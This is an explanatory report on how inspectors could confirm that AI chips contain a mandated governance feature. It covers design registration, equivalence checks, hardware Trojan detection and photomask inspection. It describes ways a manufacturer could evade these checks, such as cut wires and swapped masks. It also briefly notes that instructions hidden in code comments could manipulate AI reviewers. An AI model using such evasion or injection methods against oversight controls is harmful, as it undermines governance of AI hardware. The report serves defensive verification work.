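# Confirming that manufactured AI chips contain a mandated governance feature

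## What has to be confirmed and how an AI chip is made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data centres install accelerators by the thousand, and a few companies design nearly all of the most powerful ones. Researchers and legislators have proposed laws and treaties that would require these chips to carry a governance feature, meaning circuitry and firmware (low-level software that runs on the chip itself) that let an authority check or limit what the chip does. A finished accelerator holds tens of billions of transistors under a sealed lid, and nobody can tell from the outside whether they include the required circuit. An inspector, who may be a regulator, a treaty body or a laboratory working for either, therefore needs a way to check for the circuit after the chip is made.

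### Three examples of a governance feature

Location verification is the feature closest to use. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times how long it takes to get back a reply that cryptographically proves the chip's identity. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a server there gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. Interference on the line can only lengthen the delay, so to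 get a false confirmation, a smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and have a machine near the server answer in its place. The parts of the silicon that have to be confirmed are therefore the key storage and the circuit that signs replies.

An operating licence goes further, because it can stop the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a dedicated security module that ties the chip's operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module could use a public key to check signatures and a clock or counter to tell when a licence has expired. Without a valid licence, the module withholds a signal that the arithmetic cores need.

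Usage metering records how much work a chip has done. Counters beside the arithmetic units add up operations, and the chip signs the total so that its owner cannot alter it before it reaches the authority. CNAS gives the example of an AI developer proving how much computation a training run used without handing over the data.

CNAS also sketched a design that could support all of these. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and any licence that applies are valid and up to date. The later proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is similar. According to CNAS, current AI chips already have some of the parts. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the rest, with most of the work going into tamper resistance.

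### Who might require one

In the near term, the authority most likely to require the feature is an exporting state, in practice the United States, acting through Commerce Department export rules. A group of allies could also act together because, as CNAS points out, a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. A treaty on large-scale AI training could impose the same requirement on rivals, but that is further off, and compliance would be much harder to inspect.

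The current case is an American bill, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which is meant to catch smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. Representative Bill Huizenga, with seven co-sponsors from both parties, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by mid-July it was headed for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which passes every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, with the text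 of the whole package due within days. As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet been enacted.

None of the versions published so far requires anyone to check the silicon. The fullest recent one is U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. Periodic audits at the customer's site would meet the definition, even if the auditor only counted boxes in the data centre without opening any. So would periodic attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or timed pings of the kind described above, run through software or firmware.

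The same text also limits what Commerce must require. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch. An operating licence is, almost by definition, a mechanism of the second kind. The duties do not apply to companies that fabricate chips without designing them, which excludes the foundry, where a check on the silicon would naturally begin. The only opening for new circuitry comes two years after enactment, when the Secretary must assess "enhanced" mechanisms, including how easily someone could tamper with them and what circumvention at scale would cost, and may then require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, estimated from the similar deadlines in the March version that such a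 requirement might take about four years to arrive.

The budget fits this reading. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the extra work would require ten full-time staff and $12 million over 2026–2031. That covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not a laboratory.

People have disagreed about whether the industry can meet even the lighter duty. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. This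 disagreement is about firmware and servers. A law or treaty that required particular circuits would need an inspection system that the Chip Security Act does not create.

### From design to finished part

Engineers start designing an AI chip by writing code that describes what each block should do. They buy many standard blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Most of the gates are standard cells, ready-made layouts of small logic functions that recur millions of times across the chip. Other software positions the cells and routes the wires between them. The result is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in GDSII or OASIS format.

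Handing over the finished layout file for manufacture is called tape-out. After tape-out, changing a circuit means making new photomasks, the patterned plates from which the foundry prints each layer. A leading-edge chip needs several dozen masks, which together are called its mask set. The foundry prints the layers one at a time on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, with the transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more levels of metal wiring above them. This takes months, and the wafers move through the factory in lots, usually of 25.

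Each wafer carries many copies of the same rectangle of circuitry. Probes touch every copy for a first electrical test, and a saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies. A packager mounts the good dies, usually with stacks of memory beside them, on a base that connects them to each other and to the outside. During the final test of the finished package, equipment also blows tiny fuses on the die. These fuses can store the chip's identity, switch off faulty cores and close the test access that engineers used during development.

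Several companies may handle the chip while it is being made, and the feature can be lost or altered at any of them. "The manufacturer" here means the designer, foundry and packager together.

| Stage | What exists at the end | Who holds it | How the feature could be lost or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Code for each block | Designer, with blocks from outside suppliers | An engineer omits the feature or writes in a bypass |
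| Netlist and layout | Netlist, then layout file | Designer | A late edit disconnects it |
| Tape-out | Layout file, delivered | Foundry | The delivered file differs from the one the inspector saw |
| Photomasks | Mask set | Foundry or a separate mask shop | Someone alters a few wiring masks, or makes a second set |
| Wafer processing | Finished wafers | Foundry | Some wafers come from the other masks |
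| First test and cutting | Separate dies | Foundry or test house | Dies from another source join the batch |
| Packaging | Package | Packager | A different die goes under the lid |
| Final test | Working part with fuses set | Packager or test house, using the designer's test program | Fuses switch the feature off or leave test access open |

The wiring masks are worth checking closely. Designers routinely fix mistakes by changing only a few metal layers, because this is cheaper than making a new mask set. Somebody could use the same cheaper method to disconnect a security module from the rest of the chip while leaving all of the module's transistors in place.

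### Five claims inside one

"The chip contains the feature" sounds like a single fact. An inspector has to establish five, and evidence for one may be worth little for another. With an operating licence as the example, they are:

- **The circuit is present.** The module that checks licences is on the die.
- **The chip cannot run without it.** The arithmetic cores depend on the module's output, and no fuse, pin or test mode lets them start without it.
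- **It works as specified.** The module accepts valid licences, rejects expired and forged ones, and keeps time correctly.
- **Nothing added disables it.** No other circuit on the die or in the package can switch the module off or feed it a false answer.
- **Every unit is alike.** What the inspector found in the chips examined also holds for the chips nobody examined.

A microscope image can show whether one chip contains the module, but it reveals little about how the module behaves. Electrical tests show that more cheaply, though they can miss a bypass that they don't trigger. Neither method can establish from a single chip that other chips match it. Even chips that nobody has tampered with can differ, because designers often sell dies with different faulty cores switched off.

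Presence is the easiest of these to show because the inspector knows what to look for. The registered design gives the circuit's position, shape and expected responses, and a match in all three is strong evidence. Showing that nothing harmful has been added is harder, because it means ruling out any hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry. A typical Trojan has a trigger that responds to a rare condition and a payload that then does the damage, for instance by forcing the "licence valid" signal on. A Trojan made of 1,000 transistors would be only one part in 80 million of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion. If its trigger is a particular 64-bit number, a tester that tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to go through them all.

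To confirm that a chip has no hidden additions, an inspector can compare it with its registered design. If an expert review finds the design clean and everything on the die matches it, nothing has been added. This takes far more work than looking for one block, because the comparison has to cover the whole die. It also depends entirely on the review, because a die with a Trojan that was already in the registered design will still match.

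Nvidia has faced the same asymmetry from the other side. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its processors, and that the company replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. A sceptical buyer has no quick way to check this. Some researchers doubt that rival states could ever trust each other's chips, whatever inspection they agreed on.

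Firmware complicates all five claims. Much of a location or metering feature may be code that the chip loads when it starts, and images of the silicon can't show which code the chip will run next year. Inspection can confirm the first instructions the chip executes, which are stored in permanent memory on the chip, and the circuit that checks the signature on whatever loads next. Together these ensure that the chip runs only firmware signed with the right key. But the designer normally holds that key, and could later sign a version without the feature and send it to every chip in the field. Each chip would accept it because the signature is valid. To confirm the part of the feature that is in firmware, an inspector needs attestation, which is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the firmware it runs, and probably some control over who may sign firmware.

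### Who might break the rule, and on what scale

How thorough an inspection must be depends on who made the chips. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, mostly with chip users in mind. When the maker is the suspect, it helps to imagine three different companies.

A careless maker wants to comply but makes a mistake. For example, it might tape out an old version of the module, or a test program might fail to blow a required fuse. Because the maker hides nothing and its mistakes tend to repeat across the whole design or a whole production lot, a modest inspection will usually find them.

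A cost-cutting maker knows the rule but would rather not pay to comply. It might skip a slow test of the feature, or ship chips in which the module failed but everything else works. It will hide this if doing so is cheap. Because it has a business to lose, a fair chance of being caught and heavily fined may be enough to deter it.

A state-backed maker may have the cooperation of its designer, foundry and packager, and it can pay for a second mask set. It may want only a limited number of unrestricted chips, for a military or intelligence programme, and it can employ people who know exactly how the inspector works. The drafters of a treaty between rival states would have to plan for such a maker from the start, whereas export law aimed at domestic companies mostly has to deal with companies that are careless or cutting costs.

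An illustrative run of 1,000,000 accelerators, with one main die each, takes about 16,700 wafers at 60 usable dies per wafer. At 25 wafers per lot, that is 667 lots of 1,500 dies. About 60 whole dies of the largest printable size, 26 by 33 mm, fit on a 300 mm wafer, so 60 usable dies is a generous figure that assumes nearly all of them can be sold.

A careless error in the layout file would be in all 1,000,000 chips, so examining any one of them would reveal it. A wrong fuse setting in a single lot would affect 1,500 chips, or 0.15% of the run. A state that wanted 10,000 unrestricted accelerators would need 167 wafers, or seven of the 667 lots.

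## Registering the design that chips will be compared with

An inspector needs a reference to compare with an image of a die or a list of its electrical responses. The reference can be the registered design files, which engineers call the golden design, or a golden chip, which is a physical chip that has already passed a thorough examination. If neither is available, the inspector can compare the chips in a batch with one another.

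A golden design covers the most because it specifies every gate and wire. The same files can be used to check masks, predict test results and match microscope images. They leave out whatever the manufacturer sets later, such as fuses and firmware, unless the inspector asks for those too. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, points out that users of today's secure processors have to trust both that the design is sound and that the manufacturer built the chip to it. Comparing silicon with a golden design tests only whether the manufacturer followed the design, so it can't detect a flaw that was already there.

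A golden chip is useful for quick measurements of power use or timing, which are hard to predict from design files. But it is only as trustworthy as the examination it passed. Chips from the same production line also naturally differ a little, and this variation may hide a small alteration. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) warns that these differences can make a direct comparison unreliable even when a golden chip is available.

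Comparing chips with one another needs no outside standard and can reveal a minority of chips that differ. In the illustrative run of 1,000,000 accelerators, seven altered lots out of 667 might stand out. But if an error in the layout file left the licence module out of all million chips, the comparison would miss it because the chips would still match one another.

For a mandated feature, the golden design has to be the main reference. Researchers who study hardware Trojans often assume they won't have one, and *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) starts from that assumption. A regulator is better placed than an ordinary buyer to obtain the golden design because it can make registration a condition of sale.

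### What the manufacturer deposits

The manufacturer can deposit the design files, or keep them and deposit a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the manufacturer deposits a hash today and shows the inspector the files next year, under whatever confidentiality rules apply, the inspector can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the registered files.

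A hash shows only that a design file is identical to the one that was hashed. Wang (2026) makes the same point about verification records in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on evidence in hardware design. A manufacturer can hash a design that has no licence module, so depositing hashes is only worthwhile if the inspector also has a right to open the files.

A GDSII file stores the time it was last modified, so re-saving an unchanged layout can change the file's hash. The register therefore has to refer to one exact copy of the file, and the foundry has to receive that copy.

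A useful deposit should include the layout file, the logic description (the code that describes each block), the netlist, the layouts of the standard cells, the contents of the chip's permanent memory, and the fuse settings for each product the manufacturer sells. It also has to include later revisions. Wang proposes recording which results depend on which files, and treating every result that depends on a changed file as void until someone repeats the check. This rule is strict, but a late change to a few wiring layers could disconnect the feature, so reusing an earlier approval would be risky.

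Wang also argues that whoever proposes a design change should not be able to weaken the acceptance criteria or turn an inconclusive result into a pass. In a registration scheme, this means the inspector writes the rules to be proved, runs the software on its own computers, and records any check that times out as unfinished.

### Following the feature from code to layout

Reviewers start with the logic description, the last version of the design that a person can comfortably read. They find the licence module and work out what it does. They then have to establish that the arithmetic cores depend on it, which is harder to do by reading because a route around the module could be anywhere in the chip. They can write the dependence as a rule, "the cores never run without a valid licence", and use a model checker, software that searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. As Wang notes,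 a bounded search rules out violations only up to a stated number of clock cycles, and a simulation covers only the cases that somebody ran. A full proof covers every case, provided its assumptions about the rest of the chip are right.

A licence gate can be small enough to check by hand. A simple one could consist of two AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The first combines "signature valid" and "in date" to make "licence OK". The second combines "licence OK" with "start request" to make "run", which switches on the cores.

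If the registered code also let the cores run whenever a "debug" signal was 1, the model checker would return a case where the cores run with debug on and no licence. If nobody had written the rule, no later comparison would catch the problem.

Equivalence checking, which tests mathematically whether two versions of a circuit behave identically, extends the result from the code to the netlist. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) defines two versions as equivalent if, after one cycle of reset, they produce the same outputs in every later cycle under any sequence of inputs. When the check finishes, it gives either a proof of equivalence or a counterexample, which is an input for which the two versions disagree.

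Now suppose the code is right but the netlist lacks the connection between the two AND gates, and the unconnected input of the second gate is fixed at 1. With the start request on, the two versions behave like this:

| Signature valid | In date | "Run" in the code | "Run" in the faulty netlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The equivalence check would return one of the first three rows as a counterexample. An engineer who tested only with valid licences would see only the last row, where the faulty circuit behaves correctly.

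Layout-versus-schematic checking then links the netlist to the layout file. Software reads the shapes on each layer, works out where they form transistors and where metal joins them, and rebuilds a netlist from the drawing. It compares this with the approved netlist, device by device and wire by wire. Excluding the power supply, the licence gate has five wires: three inputs, "licence OK" and "run". If a gap in the drawing splits the "licence OK" wire in two, the rebuilt netlist has six wires, and the software reports the break. Someone who only looked for the module would miss the break, because both gates are still in place.

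Designers already run both checks before tape-out, so the inspector would mostly be repeating routine work independently, though that work isn't always easy. *SynFuzz* (2025) lists cases in which equivalence checking does badly, including when design software heavily restructures the circuit and when wires are renamed and the checker cannot match them up. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) adds that checkers can raise false alarms, or never finish, on large designs whose behaviour depends on earlier inputs. The proofs in *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written circuits, covered only 30 clock cycles, or 30 nanoseconds on a chip running at 1 GHz. A licence timer counts for weeks, so a proof of that depth would cover only a tiny fraction of its operation.

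Arithmetic circuits are particularly hard to check, and AI chips consist largely of circuits that multiply numbers and add up the products. *RTLREX* (2026) describes one test circuit that adds 13 products and has 830 input bits, so trying every input would take about 10^250 steps. Its method splits a stalled proof into smaller ones and combines the results. The licence module should be far simpler than this test circuit. An inspector could also ask the manufacturer to turn off aggressive optimisation inside the module, so that each storage element in the code has an obvious counterpart in the netlist and the check can go through them one at a time.

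Designers normally add scan chains, the test paths that link a chip's storage elements, after the code is finished, so they run the equivalence check with test mode switched off. That check would miss a route that started the cores in test mode. The inspector therefore has to check the "no licence, no run" rule again on the netlist with test mode on.

### How well tools find hidden logic

All of these checks cover only what the inspector thought to look for. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large registered design contains no hidden logic. The 2023 golden-free method is guaranteed to find a Trojan however long its trigger sequence, but only in accelerators where one computation does not affect the next. A licence module has to store the date and the current licence, so the guarantee does not cover it. For most designs, the inspector has to rely on expert reading, helped by software that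 looks for suspicious patterns.

That software does well when the patterns are familiar. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, organised a 2025 contest in which teams looked for ten known types of Trojan in 60 netlists they had not seen, 20 of them clean. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a program with one search rule for each type, except for two similar types that share a rule. The program judged 95% of the clean netlists correctly (19 of 20), against 70% for the top five teams. On the infected netlists it averaged an F1 score of 0.957. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool flags most of the Trojan's gates and little else. A maker who wanted to hide something would presumably avoid the ten published types.

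Programs that detect hardware Trojans score much lower on unfamiliar circuits. The standard benchmark collection, Trust-Hub, contains several infected versions of the same few host circuits, so a program can train on one version and be tested on another that is nearly identical. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this overlap raises scores. With gates from all 16 netlists mixed together, their two best detectors had F1 scores of 0.914 and 0.946. When they kept every version of the tested host circuit out of the training data, which is closer to the situation of an inspector looking at a new accelerator, both fell to about 0.46. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only five families of host circuit, but scores fell in all five.

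False alarms are the other problem. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026), the better-scoring detector trained on Trust-Hub circuits found 69% of Trojan gates, and 48% of the gates it flagged were Trojan gates. It wrongly flagged 4.74 gates in every 1,000, a rate that would produce about 47,000 false alarms in a block of ten million gates.

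Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, tested a program under conditions closer to an inspector's, with no reference design and netlists of up to 9.87 million nodes. The program ranks the nodes from most to least suspicious. On average, the top 10% of the list contained 60% of the Trojan nodes. On the largest design it contained 90%, but an analyst would have had to look through nearly a million nodes and would still have missed 17 of the 171 Trojan nodes. The Trust-Hub circuits they used contained no test circuitry, which tends to look suspicious in the same way as Trojans, so the results on a real chip could be worse.

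AI models that read the code directly have produced the highest scores, but some of these scores are among the least informative. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.99, but about 80% of the designs in its set contained Trojans, and one AI model wrote all of those Trojans. Calling every design infected would score 0.89 on the infected class. Attackers can also adapt. A survey by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, describes an automated system that kept reworking its Trojans until 83% of them got past neural-network detectors.

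Current general-purpose models are useful but uneven reviewers. In *SecRTL-Bench*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 413 security flaws in open hardware designs, most of them changes to a single line, and tested nine models on detecting, locating and repairing them. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 59.83 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, 91% across flawed and clean designs combined. But in the same trial it scored below 5 out of 100 for identifying the right lines, and an inspector can't do much about a flaw without knowing where it is.

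Models do better with more support. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, gave teams of AI agents a description of what each project was meant to protect, and had them use the project's own test software to reproduce suspected bugs. Maintainers of three open security-chip projects confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. With the stronger of two models, the agents found 17 of 34 known bugs in one project's firmware. Results also varied between scans. Five runs with the weaker model turned up 25 issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. A clean report from one scan is therefore weak evidence that the code is free of bugs, and an inspector should plan to run many. The system also assumes that the code under review contains nothing meant to manipulate the AI, such as instructions hidden in comments. A hostile manufacturer might well include some,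 and removing comments before the scan would stop only the crudest attempts.

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated AI workflow to check one block of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The block receives configuration commands and passes them to the units that do the computation. The AI identified what needed protecting and wrote a test plan, and a simulator ran 31 requests. Thirty reached internal units with no check on who had sent them, and the last went to an unused address. The finding applies only to that block, since other circuits may filter requests before they arrive. An inspector examining a licence gate would similarly have to check whether commands can reach the cores without passing through it. The evidence in this study came from the simulator's record, so it did not depend on trusting the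 AI's claims.

### What open designs contribute

The governance feature itself need not be secret. OpenTitan is a published design for a root of trust, the part of a system that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Caliptra is a similar open design for data-centre chips. MacDonald and colleagues note that both already ship in products, with OpenTitan in Chromebooks. If a law or treaty specified such an open module, anyone could examine it years before a particular chip existed, and inspectors from rival states could each compare the module in a deposited design with the same public version.

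Openness allowed outsiders to find the 64 new bugs in these designs, though it hadn't prevented them. Finding such bugs matters because nobody can patch a flaw in the circuitry or the permanent start-up code after fabrication. Much of the chip stays closed even when the module is open. The manufacturer still has to connect the module to its own cores, and those connections determine whether the chip can run without a licence. The physical layout usually remains confidential too, because it contains the foundry's cell designs.

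### Designing a chip for later inspection

Some design choices take little effort at this stage and save a lot of work later. The rule could require the designer to put the whole feature in one compact block at a registered position. An inspector with a microscope would then have a small area to examine, rather than gates scattered among billions of others. But if the block has only one output wire, someone could disable it by cutting that wire. It would be better to keep the block together but have each group of cores check the block's output separately, and to register all those connections. The block should also avoid cells that have different functions but look the same in an image.

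Unused space in a layout is worth reducing because someone could use it to add circuitry after the design has left the inspector's hands. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs and found that every existing defence left openings. It concluded that filling the transistor layer was not enough and that designers should also crowd the wiring around sensitive signals. Filling every gap with cells whose removal would be noticed is impractical because the wires would no longer fit, so designers start with the gaps nearest the governance feature. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reported a later exercise at the 7 nm node, in which even highly optimised layouts from four competing design teams kept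 at least some exploitable weaknesses. Hardening the layout makes tampering more difficult and leaves less empty area for an inspector to worry about, but it can't replace checks on the masks and the finished chips.

The manufacturer can also publish expected test responses with the registration. Software simulates the approved netlist and lists the outputs that a correct chip should give for chosen inputs. For the licence gate, four tests would cover every case with the start request on, and three of them should leave the cores switched off. A real module needs many thousands of tests, including expired and forged licences as well as valid ones. Any laboratory with a tester could then run them on a finished chip without seeing the layout.

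## Checking tape-out data and photomasks before production

A photomask prints the same pattern on every die, so an inspector who checks one mask has checked that layer for every chip the mask will print. No later physical examination covers so many chips at once. If the foundry prints the illustrative run of 1,000,000 accelerators with four mask sets, each set prints 250,000 dies on about 4,175 wafers, or 167 lots. If somebody has cut the "licence OK" wire on one mask, the inspector can find the gap before the foundry processes any wafers and without destroying any chips.

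### How many masks there are to check

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading AI chips, uses 81 masks in its N5 process, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Nvidia's H100 is made with a process from the same family. Cadence estimated about 75 masks from a graph TSMC presented, and over 100 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print in one step what older light sources need several masks to print. Newer processes use EUV more. The first version of TSMC's N3 had about 25 EUV layers, almost double N5's number, according to SemiAnalysis, but TSMC does not seem to have published its total mask count.

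On a panel in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, the lithographer Harry Levinson cited a cost of $10 million to $20 million for the mask set of a highly complex chip. For a set of 81 masks, that averages roughly $125,000 to $250,000 each, though EUV masks cost more than the others. Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron pointed out that EUV masks also wear out sooner, so the foundry has to keep buying replacements.

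High-volume production also needs duplicate masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Russell said that Micron uses them to keep its scanners (the machines that print the wafers) running while staff clean or inspect other masks. Four full sets of 81 would contain 324 masks, but four is an assumption, because Russell gave no number and foundries rarely disclose one. A foundry might duplicate only its EUV masks and replace them one at a time, so an inspector should register individual masks rather than whole sets.

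### Why the mask does not look like the layout

After tape-out, the foundry adds to the layout file. It draws a protective ring around the die, fills empty areas with dummy shapes, and places test patterns and alignment marks around the edge. If a layer is too dense to print in one step, software splits its shapes across two or more masks.

The largest change comes from optical proximity correction. Light spreads out when it meets shapes about as small as its wavelength, so a plain rectangle on the mask would print with rounded corners and shortened ends. Correction software simulates the printed result and shifts the edges of each shape to compensate, repeating until the simulated print is close enough to the layout. It also adds assist features, thin bars that improve the printing of nearby shapes but are too small to print themselves. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and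 AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modern chip's layout contains trillions of polygons. At 7 nm and below, masks have been moving from right-angled shapes to curves.

Finally, in a step called fracturing, software cuts the corrected shapes into simple pieces and saves them in a format specific to the mask writer, the machine that draws the mask with electron beams. The mask writer draws everything at four times its final size.

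A wire that should be 20 nm wide and 200 nm long is a rectangle with four corners in the layout file. A direct copy on the mask would measure 80 by 800 nm. The corrected shape might have widened ends, a wavy outline and an assist bar on each side, and fracturing might split it into dozens of pieces. If the process works as intended, the wire on the wafer still measures 20 by 200 nm.

A simple hash comparison stops working once the foundry starts preparing the data, because the mask data is supposed to differ from the registered layout. Their hashes will differ whether or not anyone has cheated. Even running the same correction twice may not produce identical files if the foundry has updated its models or the software saves the shapes in a different order. The mask itself is a patterned plate, so it has no hash.

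Hashes can still protect each file between steps. *Silicon provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes using hashes and digital signatures to link design files, manufacturing records and finished silicon. Such a chain would reveal a later edit to a signed file, but not whether the foundry had run the correction on a different layout and then signed the result.

An edit at this stage would need few people. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one person with access to the files could replace a standard cell with another from the same library, and that normal production would carry the change through to the chips. Accidental errors also occur at this stage. Mask makers surveyed in 2017 named data preparation errors as the leading cause of returned masks, at 28% (*eBeam Initiative surveys report increased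 optimism for EUV and new photomask trends*, Semiconductor Digest).

### Checking the data

The inspector can start by witnessing tape-out. This takes an ordinary computer and permission to be present when the foundry receives the layout file. The inspector hashes the foundry's copy and compares the result with the deposited hash. A match proves that the foundry received the registered design, but the foundry may still use a different one.

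To link the registered layout to the mask data, the inspector can rerun the correction and compare the results. This requires the foundry's software, settings and models of how light and chemicals behave in its process, which are among its most valuable secrets. It also requires a lot of computing. Singh writes in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that a typical mask set can take 30 million CPU hours or more. Singh works for Nvidia, which sells a faster alternative, and says that 350 systems built on its H100 chips can replace 40,000 CPU systems. If each CPU system counts as one CPU, either installation would need about a month. One rerun would cover all four mask sets, because the foundry writes duplicates from the same data.

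An inspector could instead simulate what the foundry's finished mask data would print and compare the result with the registered layout. This should take much less computation than the correction software, which repeats the simulation many times. It has to allow for small differences in edge position, but a missing wire or an extra transistor would be a far larger difference. The comparison would also expose a wire disguised as an assist feature, because the simulation would predict that the wire prints. The inspector still needs a model of the foundry's process, and a dishonest foundry could supply one that wrongly predicts the extra wire won't print. Printing a few test patterns and measuring them would be a way to check the model.

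If either comparison succeeds, the inspector knows that the mask data would produce the registered circuit. The inspector then has to find out whether the mask shop used that data.

### Comparing each mask with its data

Mask makers already check masks against the data used to make them, because a defect on a mask would appear on every die. In die-to-database inspection, a machine scans the mask, and software calculates from the mask data the image a perfect mask would produce. The system then reports every place where the two images differ. KLA sells machines that do this for optical and EUV masks, including as a last check before a mask leaves the shop.

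Those machines also offer die-to-die inspection, which compares two copies of the same die on one mask. This would miss an alteration that appears in both copies, and it can't be used for the largest AI chips, because their masks have room for only one copy of the die. *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (2023) describes a machine that can check such single-die masks against their data. It also warns that curved shapes greatly increase data volume and processing time.

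That machine, made by the Japanese company Lasertec, is actinic, meaning that it uses the same 13.5 nm light as EUV production. Older machines use 193 nm light. *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024) reports that an actinic machine improved imaging resolution by a factor of 4.7. It could also inspect a mask through its pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern, which 193 nm machines cannot do with EUV masks. *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that people in the industry expected the share of EUV masks checked with actinic machines to rise from 30% in 2023 to 63% in 2026.

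Published inspection times are scarce. *Future proofing photomask quality for 3nm and beyond*, an article from a software vendor, gives three to five hours for an EUV mask on an optical machine. If every mask took that long, 324 masks would need 972 to 1,620 hours, or about six to ten weeks on one machine running continuously. The actual time could be quite different because most of the masks are not EUV masks and actinic machines work at other speeds. Lasertec (2025) says its newest model for chip factories is three times as fast as its first.

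Optical inspection machines should be able to detect a single cut wire. A 20 nm gap in a 20 nm wire measures 80 by 80 nm on the mask, and according to the same vendor article, optical machines can detect defects as small as roughly 20 to 50 nm. The greater risk is that the machine compares the mask with the wrong data. If somebody edited the data before the mask shop wrote the mask, the altered mask will match the edited file. The inspector therefore has to load the file that passed the earlier check and confirm its hash. It would also be sensible to bring a test mask with a few known cuts to make sure the machine reports them.

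A match proves that this mask carried the right pattern when it was inspected. Fujimura, whose company D2S makes software for mask production, told Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV pellicle may last only about a week and that the mask needs a new inspection after each replacement. Levinson thought that the maker of a large die, such as an 800 mm² graphics processor, would probably want a pellicle despite the trouble. An AI chip's EUV masks may therefore leave the scanner many times during a production run. Someone could alter or swap a mask each time, but the foundry's re-inspection also gives the inspector a regular chance to check it again.

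### Logging which mask prints which lot

Even if all 324 masks pass, the state-backed maker that wants 10,000 unrestricted accelerators could produce the seven lots it needs without a complete fifth mask set. It could order two altered wiring masks, for $250,000 to $500,000 in total at average prices, and use registered masks for the other 79 layers. Inspecting the registered masks again would reveal nothing wrong because they wouldn't have changed. Swapping an altered mask into one of the four registered sets for a few days would have the same effect.

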